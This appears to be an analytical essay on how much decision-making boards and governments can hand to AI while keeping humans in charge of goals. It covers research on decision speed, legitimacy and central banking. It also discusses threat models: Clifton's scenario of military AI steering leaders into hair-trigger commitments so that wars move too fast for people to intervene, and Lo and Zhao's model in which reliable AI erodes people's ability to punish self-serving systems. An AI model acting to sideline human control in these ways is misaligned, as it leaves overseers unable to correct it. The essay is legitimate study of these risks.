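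In the industries that the 2008 financial crisis hit hardest, companies that had already delegated more decisions to local managers did better than those that had delegated less. The opposite result was also plausible, because although local managers see changes first, headquarters may find it easier to make painful cuts. Aghion and colleagues estimate that differences in delegation account for about 15% of the variation in countries' growth after the crisis.

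This supports raising the freight company's $50 million limit in a turbulent year. It also suggests doing so early, because the successful companies had delegated before the crisis began. But Aghion and colleagues don't think delegation is best everywhere. The plant managers were also people, and their headquarters still set the company's direction, so the result supports delegating execution more clearly than delegating goals.

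In 1989 Kathleen Eisenhardt, a management scholar at Stanford, published a study of how quickly eight small computer companies made strategic decisions. Some took a few months and others a year or more, and the faster companies performed better. They used more information than the slow ones, especially up-to-date figures on the business, and compared several options at once instead of one at a time. When their executives couldn't agree, the chief executive and the manager most concerned made the choice.

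Eight companies is a small sample, and success may have made some of them decide faster. William Judge and Alex Miller studied 32 organisations in 1991 and found that fast decisions went with better results only in biotechnology, the fast-changing industry in their study. In a 2003 study of 318 companies, Robert Baum and Stefan Wally found that fast strategic decisions predicted later growth and profit. The companies that decided fastest tended to centralise strategy and leave operations to people lower down, which is close to the division of labour that advocates of human goal-setting recommend.

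These studies suggest that a board can save a lot of time by preparing better, and AI could supply the current figures and ready options that Eisenhardt's fast teams relied on. But the studies compare decisions that took months with decisions that took a year, so we can learn little from them about a market in which strategies last only days.

Quick decisions can also create pressure to decide even faster. Leslie Perlow, Gerardo Okhuysen and Nelson Repenning followed an internet start-up whose managers made quick decisions to keep up with the market. Each one committed them to more urgent decisions, and they came to feel that they had to go faster still, a pattern the researchers called a speed trap in 2002. Some of the pressure that directors feel may likewise come from their own earlier choices, and a board that can't tell this from pressure from competitors may give up its meetings unnecessarily.

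### Wars too fast to interrupt

Delay does more harm in war than in business. Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, described a scenario to Shulman (*All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*) in which two governments hand most military decisions to AI systems. The systems are trying to serve their governments but are worse at handling conflict than the leaders believe. They adopt hair-trigger commitments to retaliate and persuade the leaders, in good faith, that this is the safest policy. When something triggers those commitments, the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to step in, or they decide that their best chance is to leave the AI in charge. The fighting continues until the damage is irreparable.

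Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. An AI trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to warn of this danger. Clifton replied that leaders might see the systems do well at many other tasks and wrongly assume that they were good at this one too. Even if leaders could take back control, they might be afraid to do so during the fighting.

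In Clifton's scenario, leaders keep all their legal authority and have an intent-aligned AI, but they lose control because stepping in has become more dangerous than staying out. If the scenario is realistic, human authority over war depends on decisions leaders make in peacetime, when they still have time to refuse a hair-trigger military posture.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very rapid technological change makes it harder for rivals to settle into a stable peace, which raises the risk that they go to war, deliberately or by mistake.

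Governments have delegated even very rare decisions for lack of time. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons without his approval if they were under attack and there was clearly no time to obtain it. Detailed instructions followed by the end of 1959. In January 1961 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who faced a major Soviet attack and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own. Kennedy left the arrangement largely in place, though in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

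Eisenhower still made a human decision when he gave the power to other people, in advance and under stated conditions. But the case counts against the idea that leaders will keep control of a decision because it rarely comes up, since the lack of time to make it mattered more than how rare it was.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month Congress wrote a similar principle into American defence law. The Lima statement isn't a treaty and has no means of checking compliance. As of October 2026, the two governments did not appear to have made it binding. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so an AI could still produce the warning and the recommendation that a president has a few minutes to consider.

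A country may give up fairly little by promising to leave nuclear launch decisions to people. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a country with submarines that would survive a first strike can still retaliate afterwards, so it gains little from a machine that decides in a second instead of ten minutes. A similar promise would be much harder to keep in a cyberattack or a close-range drone fight, where the side that decides faster often wins. A fast cyber conflict could also damage the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, and leaders might then have to decide whether to launch based on bad information.

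### Instructions written in advance

Leaders can sometimes make a decision in advance, so they don't have to be available when it comes up, by giving conditional instructions that set goals, limits and triggers. The freight company's board might tell its AI to expand refrigerated freight, never to let debt exceed 30% of assets, to match rival bids of up to $80 million for depots on certain routes, and to cut long-haul services if fuel prices rise by 40%.

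Such instructions can save a lot of time. Take the company that AI could have sped up 100 times but sped up only 50 times because work stopped for board decisions. If the instructions settle nine in ten of those decisions, the speedup rises from 50 times to 91. But if faster competition also makes such decisions ten times as common, the speedup falls back to 50.

The directors can't write a rule for every situation. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways, and rules that make sense separately may conflict. For example, fuel prices might rise by 40% in the same week that a rival goes bankrupt and its long-haul routes come up for sale. Under one rule, the AI must cut long-haul services, but buying the routes would serve the goal of growth.

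Contracts raise the same difficulty. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that because no contract can cover every case, it matters a great deal who has the right to decide the cases it leaves out. If the AI has that right, it sets the company's goals in situations the directors failed to foresee, but if the board has it, the company has to stop and wait. As a compromise, the AI could take only steps it can reverse, such as paying a deposit or signing a one-month lease, until the directors answer. That would have kept the bankrupt rival's routes available only if the seller was willing to wait.

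Instructions can also stay in force after the circumstances they were written for have changed, as happened with the American nuclear plans that Drexler cites. Until October 1968, the standing instructions for an attack in which the president was dead or missing called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, apparently even if the attack was an accident or came from only one of them. By then the two countries had been bitterly at odds for years. President Johnson had the instructions changed, but nothing in them had required anyone to review them.

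An expiry date would deal with that. If the board's instructions lapse after six months unless the directors renew them, someone has to read them twice a year. The AI can also alert the directors before then if an assumption behind a rule no longer holds. Both measures bring back some of the meetings the instructions were meant to avoid, though the directors can schedule most of them.

Conditional instructions are riskiest when rivals write them too. A threat to respond automatically may deter an opponent, but two such threats can set each other off, as in the war Clifton describes. Clifton has suggested commitments under which a system follows its agreed procedure unless the other side gives reasons that pass a trusted process for weighing arguments. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, liked the idea but remained wary because several commitments that had once looked good to him had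 turned out to be dangerous.

People can also set triggers in advance that stop automated activity. When American share prices collapsed within minutes on 6 May 2010, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Five seconds was too short for anyone to make a considered decision, but people had decided on the pause beforehand. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index now halts all trading on American share exchanges for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020. That gives traders time to review their positions and change their programs' instructions, and because the halt applies to everyone, waiting puts no trader at a disadvantage.

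No exchange can pause the freight company and its rival at the same time. If the company's own rule stops all its purchases for a week while the directors meet, the rival can keep buying. This is one more reason to reserve such stops for decisions that can't be reversed.

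## Are people good enough at setting goals, and what do their mistakes cost?

Even if the freight company's directors have the AI's figures and a month to study them, they may still choose worse than the AI would have. If so, the company loses something whenever they overrule it, and better-organised meetings won't prevent the loss.

### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

With $1 billion of capital growing at 10% a year, the company gains about $270,000 a day. If the board approves purchases in advance and avoids ten days of stopped work a year, it saves about $2.7 million a year. Suppose the directors put $200 million into refrigerated freight against the AI's advice, the customers don't come, and the company recovers only half the money. The $100 million loss equals about 36 years of those savings.

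An AI would sometimes lose the money too, so the human board costs the company only the difference between their average losses. Suppose one allocation like this comes up every year, and the directors get it wrong 10% of the time and the AI 5%. The board's extra mistakes then cost the company an average of $5 million a year, which cuts its growth from 10% to 9.5%. After 20 years it is about 9% smaller than a rival whose AI makes the choice, whereas paying the directors made it only about 2.3% smaller. The loss recurs every year, as Krueger expected of the cost of human control. The directors could avoid it by always taking the AI's advice, but then they would no longer be making the choice.

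A company that enters the wrong market wastes money it could have used to compete, so mistakes about means help its rivals. Mistakes about ends, such as what the profit is for, need not give rivals any advantage. If the shareholders wait ten years and then build a concert hall that nobody visits, they have wasted their money, but their rivals gain no trucks or customers.

Some goals do cost a company money while it competes. If the directors keep rural routes open at a loss of $3 million a year, growth falls by 0.3 percentage points, which a rival can exploit. But the directors get the rural service they chose to pay for, and the AI can tell them the cost beforehand.

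Directors can sort most instructions into goals and means by asking whether they would still want the same thing if it earned less than the alternative. If they would drop refrigerated freight on learning that parcels paid better, it was only a means. "Take on no new debt" is a mixture, since it depends partly on a forecast of interest rates and partly on how much risk the shareholders will accept. The board could state only the second part, for example by telling the AI to keep the chance of bankruptcy below 1% a year, and let the AI decide how much to borrow. The board would then need some way to check the AI's estimate of that chance.

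### How well does AI judge strategies?

All this matters only if AI is better than people at judging how to reach a goal. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested this on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products that don't exist yet. They took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money, so nobody could know the results. Each language model compared every pair of projects in both orders, and these 870 comparisons produced a ranking. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with business degrees ranked the projects under supervision, without any technology.

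The table shows how many pairs each judge put in the right order, and how much money the judge's top five projects raised as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Judge | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by the judge's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 79% | over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 56% | 85% |
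| Random choice | 50% | 19% |

Gemini's lead over the managers in ranking the projects is very unlikely to be luck, but its lead over the best investor could be, because there were only 30 projects.

The last column is more relevant to a board that makes a few large allocations. One project raised $481,926, more than a third of the total for all 30 projects, so an investor mainly needed to find the few big winners. The managers were poor at sorting the mediocre projects but picked out the winners about as well as the good models did. That is encouraging for large groups of people but less so for nine directors, since all three investors did much worse than the managers on this measure.

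The models also differed in ways their general reputations didn't predict. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI group even though they scored well on most standard tests, and one small model beat a larger model from the same family. A board that wants to defer to an AI on strategy therefore has to test that AI on strategy. In a second sample of 26 projects, with no human judges, the models were somewhat less accurate, though the GPT-5 family and Gemini 2.5 Pro again did well.

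Csaszar and colleagues compare Kickstarter to the fruit fly in biology because it is convenient to study but far from representing the full range of strategic problems. Each project's facts fit on a page and the public decides within weeks whether to fund it, but a freight strategy takes years to show whether it works, and rivals react to it.

AI has done less well at running a company over time. In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge had GPT-4o compete with 344 people in a game that simulated the American car industry. The model beat the best people on most measures, but it coped badly with a sudden market collapse, so it was fired by the game's virtual board sooner than the two best students were. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reports that on more recent tests, leading models still write coherent strategies but have trouble adapting them, responding to competitors and finding a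 position that sets the company apart. The last weakness could matter more as AI spreads, because if every freight company asks a similar model for a strategy, several may build depots in the same places.

*Seeing Is Not Deciding* (2026) tested nine models on the kinds of decisions executives face, giving them visual business information like that on a company's dashboards. Each of the three kinds of visual information improved the models' performance by itself. When given all three at once, every model got better at forecasting risks but worse at dividing up a limited budget, which is close to what a board does.

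In October 2025, the best people were still more accurate than AI models at general forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.081, and the best model had 0.101. Extending the trend in a straight line, the institute expected the models to catch up around November 2026, though any date from December 2025 to January 2028 was plausible.

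Few company directors are superforecasters, and AI is probably already better than a typical director at predicting which of several similar projects will succeed. Researchers have not shown that it is better than a good board at steering a company through several years of surprises. But most of the models in these tests are less capable than the best available in 2026, and AI has been improving relative to people.

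### What does a person add to a better judge?

Directors don't necessarily do better by combining their own judgement with an AI's. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to lose accuracy in making decisions but do better in creating something, such as a text. Adding a person also tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was.

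Later evidence on decisions mostly supports the same conclusion. When Csaszar and colleagues averaged Gemini's rankings with the best investor's, the result was less accurate than Gemini's rankings alone. The averaging was mechanical, so a director who considers the AI's rankings might still improve on them. One newer study that Csaszar and colleagues cite found that using a language model changed how widely people thought about a strategic problem without necessarily making their predictions more accurate, especially under time pressure. Another found that the design of the AI tool affected whether people weighed its suggestions or simply accepted them.

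Another hope was that AI would produce the ideas and people would choose among them. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) supported this in an experiment on finding useful comparisons between business situations. GPT-4 found more of the good comparisons than people did but also proposed many bad ones, and people were better at picking the right ones. By early 2026, however, Csaszar and colleagues had cited a study in which language models were also better than people at choosing.

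The Kickstarter figures give a rough idea of when a director should overrule the AI. Suppose the AI orders 79% of pairs correctly and the director 67%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 65% of the time. So the director should usually defer to the AI unless she has a specific reason to think it has missed something, such as knowing that a big customer is about to retire and sell his business.

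Redwood Research suggests that if early AI systems were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, people could make those choices until later systems were good enough. After that, it recommends deferring to AI fully, because human thinking could quickly become very uncompetitive. Redwood also recognises that it is hard to know when that point has come. Strategy gives poor feedback, so developers can't easily check whether an AI is doing it well.

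### Would anyone let a ten-year-old run the company?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thinks it will be reasonable to see human decision-making as inefficient or even a security risk, like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent enough that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

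In the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Greenblatt said that even if people as a whole stay in power, some groups might lose power because they aren't ruthless enough or don't defer enough to AI. Another participant used Christiano's reasoning to argue that this would be a one-time loss. If only 1% of people listened properly to their AI advisers, people would keep a hundredth of the influence they might have had, and that share would not shrink further.

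Someone else replied that some problems can be solved only if almost everybody chooses well. If half of the world's decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues. So one group's poor judgement can also hurt groups that chose well.

*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and human freedom, argues that markets will not force people to give up control, because the economy is ultimately about what humans value. A reply to the essay objects that if AI systems make better decisions than people, market forces will push people to hand decisions to them, even while people are nominally in charge.

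The essay and the reply are compatible if people hand over decisions about means but keep control of the ends. Davidson's comparison supports this. When a ten-year-old inherits a company, a trustee usually runs it, deciding such things as which depots to buy without asking the child. The child still owns the company and gets the money as an adult, and nobody thinks that running it entitles the trustee to the profits.

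The comparison fails in two ways. The child will grow up and may become a better manager than the trustee, while the directors will probably fall further behind the AI. Courts can also supervise a trustee, because judges understand trusts as well as trustees do, but the freight company's shareholders would have to rely on other AI systems to supervise the company's AI.

### Do people know what they want?

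If AI works out how to achieve people's goals, people may only need to know what they want. This is easy for someone setting a thermostat, but many wants are much less definite than wanting a warmer room.

In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had started enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. About 86% of these employees took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. The plan was the same, so a large share of the staff seem to have had no firm preference and accepted the default.

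An AI that puts questions to a board has the same kind of influence, even when its questions are fair and contain no lies. The directors may vote to keep the rural routes if the AI first asks whether the company should abandon the villages that gave it its start. They may vote to close the routes if it first asks whether pensioners who own shares should pay $3 million a year for half-empty trucks.

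A participant in the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper questioned Christiano's tendency to treat a bad outcome for an AI's owner as a sign that the AI was misaligned. If the owner wants two things that conflict, no AI can satisfy both wishes, so she may end up unhappy even though it followed her preferences as well as anyone could. She may also want something today, such as not having to question a cherished belief, that harms her later. The participant suggested that an AI serving unwise people won't supply the wisdom they lack. Developers could train it to favour the wishes people would endorse on reflection, but then the developers would be supplying the wisdom, and the AI would be changing its owner's mind on purpose.

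Jan Kulveit replied that he worried that if people start with conflicting values and let AI help refine them step by step, they could end up almost anywhere, including very bad places. He added that today's systems already do a good deal of this, and that the results sometimes seem surprisingly sane. Another participant thought the danger manageable because people could order an AI not to extend their values to conclusions that get them killed.

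Experiments have found that AI can both help and harm people as they form opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. People who had the assistant wrote more in favour of that side, and in a later survey their own opinions had moved towards it. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained an AI to read the written opinions of a small group and draft a statement that all its members could support. Their experiments included more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The freight company's shareholders could use a tool like that to agree on what the profits are for, though they might find it hard to tell whether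 it had identified views they already shared or changed their views.

If people set the wrong goal, nobody else is likely to correct it. For example, a company's accounts can look excellent for decades while its directors spend the profits on something the shareholders never really wanted.

Directors can protect themselves with fairly little effort by writing down what they want before the AI shows them any options, and by having a second adviser ask the same questions in a different order and with a different emphasis. If the answers match, the preference is probably genuine. If the directors vote to keep the rural routes after one version of the questions and to close them after the other, they can put off the decision or choose the course that is easier to reverse. If they put it off, though, rural customers will soon find another carrier.

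### Losing the skill

People also get worse at judgements they no longer make. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off some of the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, even those who rarely flew by hand, but many had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position, working out the next navigation step and noticing a failed instrument.

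Doctors may lose some of their own skill after they start using AI. A 2025 study followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using an AI system that points out growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, and the mix of patients may have changed.

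Today's directors often learned to recognise a bad depot by running a depot themselves. If AI carries out all the work, their successors won't have that experience, and they will judge the AI's plans mainly from the AI's reports. People's judgement about which goals to pursue may last longer, because they practise it whenever they spend their own money, bring up children or vote.

Could competition preserve some of these skills, since people who rely entirely on AI are in trouble when it fails? Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, have a model of this. Each person either keeps the ability to manage without AI or relies on it. Independence costs a fraction c of the children that the person would otherwise have. In each generation there is a probability p of an AI failure so bad that only independent people have children. If a share f of a group is independent,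 the group's long-run growth rate is

p log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) log(1 − cf).

The first term falls steeply if almost nobody is independent when the failure comes, and the second falls as more people are independent in normal times. The sum is highest at f = p/c, or with everyone independent if p is larger than c. So natural selection favours independence as a kind of insurance, but less of it when failures are rare or independence is burdensome.

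People also need independence to control AI. Lo and Zhao assume that AI systems reproduce by being deployed and copied, and that people can punish self-serving systems by restricting their copying. The more people are independent, the harsher the punishment can be. In their example, people could cut the copying of self-serving systems by 50% if everyone were independent, while an AI that behaves well gives up 20% of its growth. Good behaviour is the better strategy only if the punishment exceeds 20%, which requires at least 40% of people to be independent.

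Suppose being independent puts people at a 30% disadvantage, each generation of AI systems has a 1% chance of failing badly, and 13 AI generations pass within one human generation. The chance of a failure in a human generation is then about 12%, and selection keeps just over 40% of people independent, which is barely enough to control AI. If the chance of failure per AI generation is only 0.2%, selection keeps about 9% independent, which is far too few. In the model, more reliable AI therefore leaves people less able to control it. This happens without anyone deciding to give up control, and people get no personal reward for helping to maintain it.

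The example assumes that people can always tell which AI systems are behaving well. Lo and Zhao regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The selection they describe works through births and deaths over many human generations, far more slowly than AI progresses. Companies fail and replace one another much faster than people do, so a similar process might work more quickly on boards that have kept their own judgement. On the other hand, a few hundred well-trained inspectors might control AI better than their share of the population suggests.

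Lo and Zhao conclude that control may require institutions that preserve more independence than individuals have reason to keep. Aviation regulators already do something like this by requiring pilots to practise emergencies in simulators, and in 2013 the American aviation authority urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. The freight company's directors could practise by writing their own forecast for each large allocation before they see the AI's. This might take an hour per decision, and after some years the company would have a record of the kinds of question on which the directors' judgement was worth following.

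## Does human authority over goals earn back what it costs?

The freight company's human board costs about $7.7 million a year, with $2.7 million going to directors' pay and an average of $5 million lost to extra mistakes. A rival with no board keeps that money. Defenders of human goal-setting hope the board will earn it back through legitimacy value, the trust, legal permission and consent an organisation gains because people decide its goals.

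A company could recover the cost of keeping people in charge of its goals in several ways. A hospital might pay a little more for a carrier whose directors it can hold accountable, and drivers might stay longer. Lenders might charge less, and half a percentage point off the interest rate on $300 million of debt would save $1.5 million a year. Regulators might let the carrier do things they forbid others to do. A government gains because citizens who accept its right to decide are more willing to pay taxes and obey laws they voted against.

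### The same decision from a person, an AI or both

Researchers have tested part of this by describing a decision to people and varying who made it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human judge, an algorithm, or a judge who read an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Participants thought the algorithm was less fair than the judge alone, but that the judge with an algorithm was just as fair. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants and partly among Black liberals.

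Even a brief review by a human judge was enough to narrow the perceived fairness gap between AI and human judges, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar summary of research that compared brief and thorough reviews. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes people accept a flawed algorithm. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 264 people, who rated AI judges as less fair than human judges and mixed arrangements much like human ones.

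People's reactions to AI in government are more mixed. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain short accounts of tax, welfare and bail work. Some described officials doing the work as they do now, and others described AI doing routine parts of it with clear benefits. The AI accounts raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, about a third of a standard deviation, but also made people feel more strongly that they were losing control. The rise in trust may partly be a reaction to good news about efficiency.

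Some participants also read that the state was becoming dependent on AI and losing its own skilled staff. Their sense of losing control averaged 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.14 for those who read about human officials, and they trusted the government less than that group did. The share who felt a lack of control rose from 45.4% to 81.6%. Warnings that citizens couldn't fully challenge AI decisions, or that the AI was opaque, had effects of similar size.

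*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) comes closer to a decision about a major allocation. It surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. Either an AI or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and the regional authority had to approve them in both versions. People rated citizens' influence 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale when the AI made the proposals. The study detected no difference in how fair they thought the process was, whether they expected it to work or whether they accepted the decision. The small gap in perceived influence may reflect the missing citizens' council more than the AI, and neither version let the AI decide alone.

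In Starke and Lünich's (2020) *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, 572 participants considered European politicians deciding alone, AI deciding alone, and the two deciding together. They rated the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, as the most open to citizens. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, a report on surveys in Britain and Japan, provides the evidence closest to goal-setting itself. Respondents were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing over democratic decisions to it.

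Results conflict on whether human oversight increases the trust of customers and investors. *Ties of Trust* (2025), a study of a tool that uses a language model to analyse political speeches, found that participants trusted the tool more when people checked its output. But in an experiment in *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), people read the same investment report under four labels: a human's work, an opaque AI's, a transparent AI's, or an AI's under human supervision. The label made no difference to how they invested, and they found the supervised AI the least credible of the four. A second experiment suggested this was because readers mainly cared whether somebody competent had checked the work before they saw it, and the presence of a human didn't convince them of that.

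Some of the trust may not require a human in charge. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people thought an AI judge was fairer if it gave them a hearing and explained its decision in terms they could follow. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) studied losers' consent, the willingness of people who don't get their way to accept the outcome. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences of policy questions, and a display showed them alongside the predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants learned of decisions that went against their preferences, but those who had used the display found the process more legitimate. An AI-run company could also offer hearings and explanations, and might then earn much of the goodwill the freight company hopes to get from its directors.

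Except for the investment study, which looked at what people did with money and found no effect, these experiments measure what people say about an imaginary case. Most of them concern decisions in individual cases, which are part of carrying out goals, not setting them. They are weak evidence that customers would pay a company more because people choose its yearly objectives. If anything, they suggest that people most want a human to make an organisation's decisions about them personally, and those decisions take the most human time.

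### Where the law requires a person

Some organisations need human goal-setters to exist. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be a human being. German law has the same rule for a company's management board, and a British company needs at least one human director. A firm run entirely by AI would therefore have to find people willing to sit on its board.

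These rules guarantee that there are directors but do little to make them think. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on expert reports. In 1985 its Supreme Court did find the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent for approving the company's sale in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk and without reading the contract. The case ended in a $23.5 million settlement, but the next year the state let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did.

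A human board doesn't protect the company from liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline would presumably have owed the money no matter who set its goals. A board does give injured people someone to question and a court someone to hold responsible, which may matter more to them than to the company.

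California has gone further, but only for decisions to discipline or fire someone. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law, in force from July 2027, that forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems for these decisions. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, such as witness interviews, and can't use a decision that the person can't corroborate. The law doesn't define "primarily", so courts will probably have to.

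Suppose the freight company disciplines or fires 300 people a year in California and each case takes a reviewer two hours. That is 600 hours a year, more than a quarter of the time the nine directors spend on the whole company, and unlike the directors' hours, it grows with the workforce. Competitors in California have to do the same, so none is at a disadvantage to the others. The burden still affected what legislators could pass. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, and National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that that bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments.

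In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, took the opposite approach by presenting an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement, to reduce corruption. According to Dnews' *Αλβανία*, the opposition called this unconstitutional because Diella is neither human nor an Albanian citizen. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled against them in October 2026 and published its reasons in November.

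The opposition lost the case, but the judges agreed with much of its argument. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), they described Diella as a software platform that can't be a minister because it has no legal personality. They held that a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who legally holds the power answers for whatever the system does. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never confirmed that the arrangement was constitutional.

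The ruling settles who has formal authority over Albanian contracts, but not whether an official who signs what Diella recommends has any real authority. Rama's reason for the appointment also counts against the idea that people always trust human decision-makers more. Voters who expect officials to take bribes may prefer a machine, and a government can then gain legitimacy by replacing an official with one.

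### The inflation target in a letter

Central banking has separated setting goals from carrying them out for decades, and here too the people who carry out the goal know far more than the people who set it. In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank with goal independence chooses its own goal, such as the rate of inflation. One with instrument independence chooses how to reach a goal that somebody else has set, mainly by moving interest rates. Debelle and Fischer recommended giving central banks only instrument independence.

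Britain adopted nearly that arrangement in May 1997, when Gordon Brown, the new chancellor of the exchequer, let the Bank of England set interest rates. Since 1998 the law has required the government to state the inflation target in a public letter at least once a year. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter explaining why. The government can take back control of interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but it has never done so.

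Setting the Bank of England's inflation target takes very little of a chancellor's time. The letter that sets it is a few pages long and often repeats much of the previous one. The Bank's nine-member committee has made more than 300 interest rate decisions since 1997, and none has had to wait for the chancellor, because the old target stands until a new letter replaces it. If chancellors had spent a whole day on each letter, the total would be about six working weeks in nearly three decades.

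The inflation target has changed once. In December 2003, Brown replaced a target of 2.5% on one price index with 2% on another. The new index usually gave lower figures, so the real change was smaller than it looks. Later chancellors have altered the wording around the target, for example by mentioning climate policy in 2021. The target stayed at 2% even when inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022.

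The low rate of change could mean that the goal suits most people and needs no revision, or that setting it is a formality. The rarity of boardroom refusals is ambiguous in the same way. A chancellor could set the target at 3% by writing a letter, and the Bank would have to obey, whereas many company boards can't count on that from their chief executives. But chancellors have strong reasons to leave the target alone, because they depend on the Bank and the Treasury's economists to tell them what 3% would do, and investors might sell British bonds if they tried it.

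Elsewhere, the people carrying out a goal have decided more of what it means. In 1977 Congress told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but the Federal Reserve itself announced in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation. In Canada, the government and the central bank agree on an inflation target every five years, after the bank has done much of the research. An AI told to "make the company valuable and keep customers happy" would have to interpret its goal much as the Federal Reserve did.

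Britain did gain some investor confidence. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson (2010) found that economic news moved bond investors' expectations of British inflation many years ahead before 1997, but mostly stopped doing so afterwards. However, investors were responding to politicians giving up control of interest rates, so this is evidence for delegating execution. The chancellor's letter was meant to make it acceptable for unelected officials to hold so much power, and it has only partly succeeded. In 2023 a House of Lords committee worried that Parliament's scrutiny hadn't kept up with the Bank's growing powers. Public satisfaction with the Bank had also fallen sharply when prices rose, even though an elected politician had set the target.

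The Bank's case is still encouraging about verification. Its goal is one number in a public letter, the committee publishes its votes, and the national statistics office measures inflation, so a newspaper reader can quickly check who set the goal and whether the Bank met it. Nobody outside the freight company can check this for its refrigerated freight.

### A board that only looks in charge

Human goal-setting pays for itself if the trust it brings is worth more than it costs, and if outsiders can tell whether the board actually makes the decisions. Suppose trust is worth $8 million a year to the freight company. The directors could avoid the extra mistakes that come from setting goals themselves by approving whatever the AI proposes, and if nobody noticed, the company would still get the $8 million.

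| Arrangement | Value of trust per year | Cost per year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No board | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Board that always follows the AI | $8 million | $2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| Board that decides for itself | $8 million | $7.7 million | $0.3 million |

Both boards bring in more than they cost, but the nominal one has a much higher net return. Legitimacy can therefore give the company a reason to keep a board while also giving it a reason to take away the board's real authority. The results on human judges make this worse, since people considered a brief review as fair as a thorough one.

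Outsiders can change the sum by checking. If a hollow board costs the company G in trust and a further L in fines or lost customers when somebody exposes it, and the chance of exposure each year is q, then a real board is the better choice when

q × (G + L) > S,

where S is the yearly saving from hollowing the board out. Here S is $5 million. If exposure costs only that year's $8 million, inspectors would have to catch more than 62% of hollow boards every year. If they catch one in ten, exposure has to cost more than $50 million, which is about six years' worth of trust.

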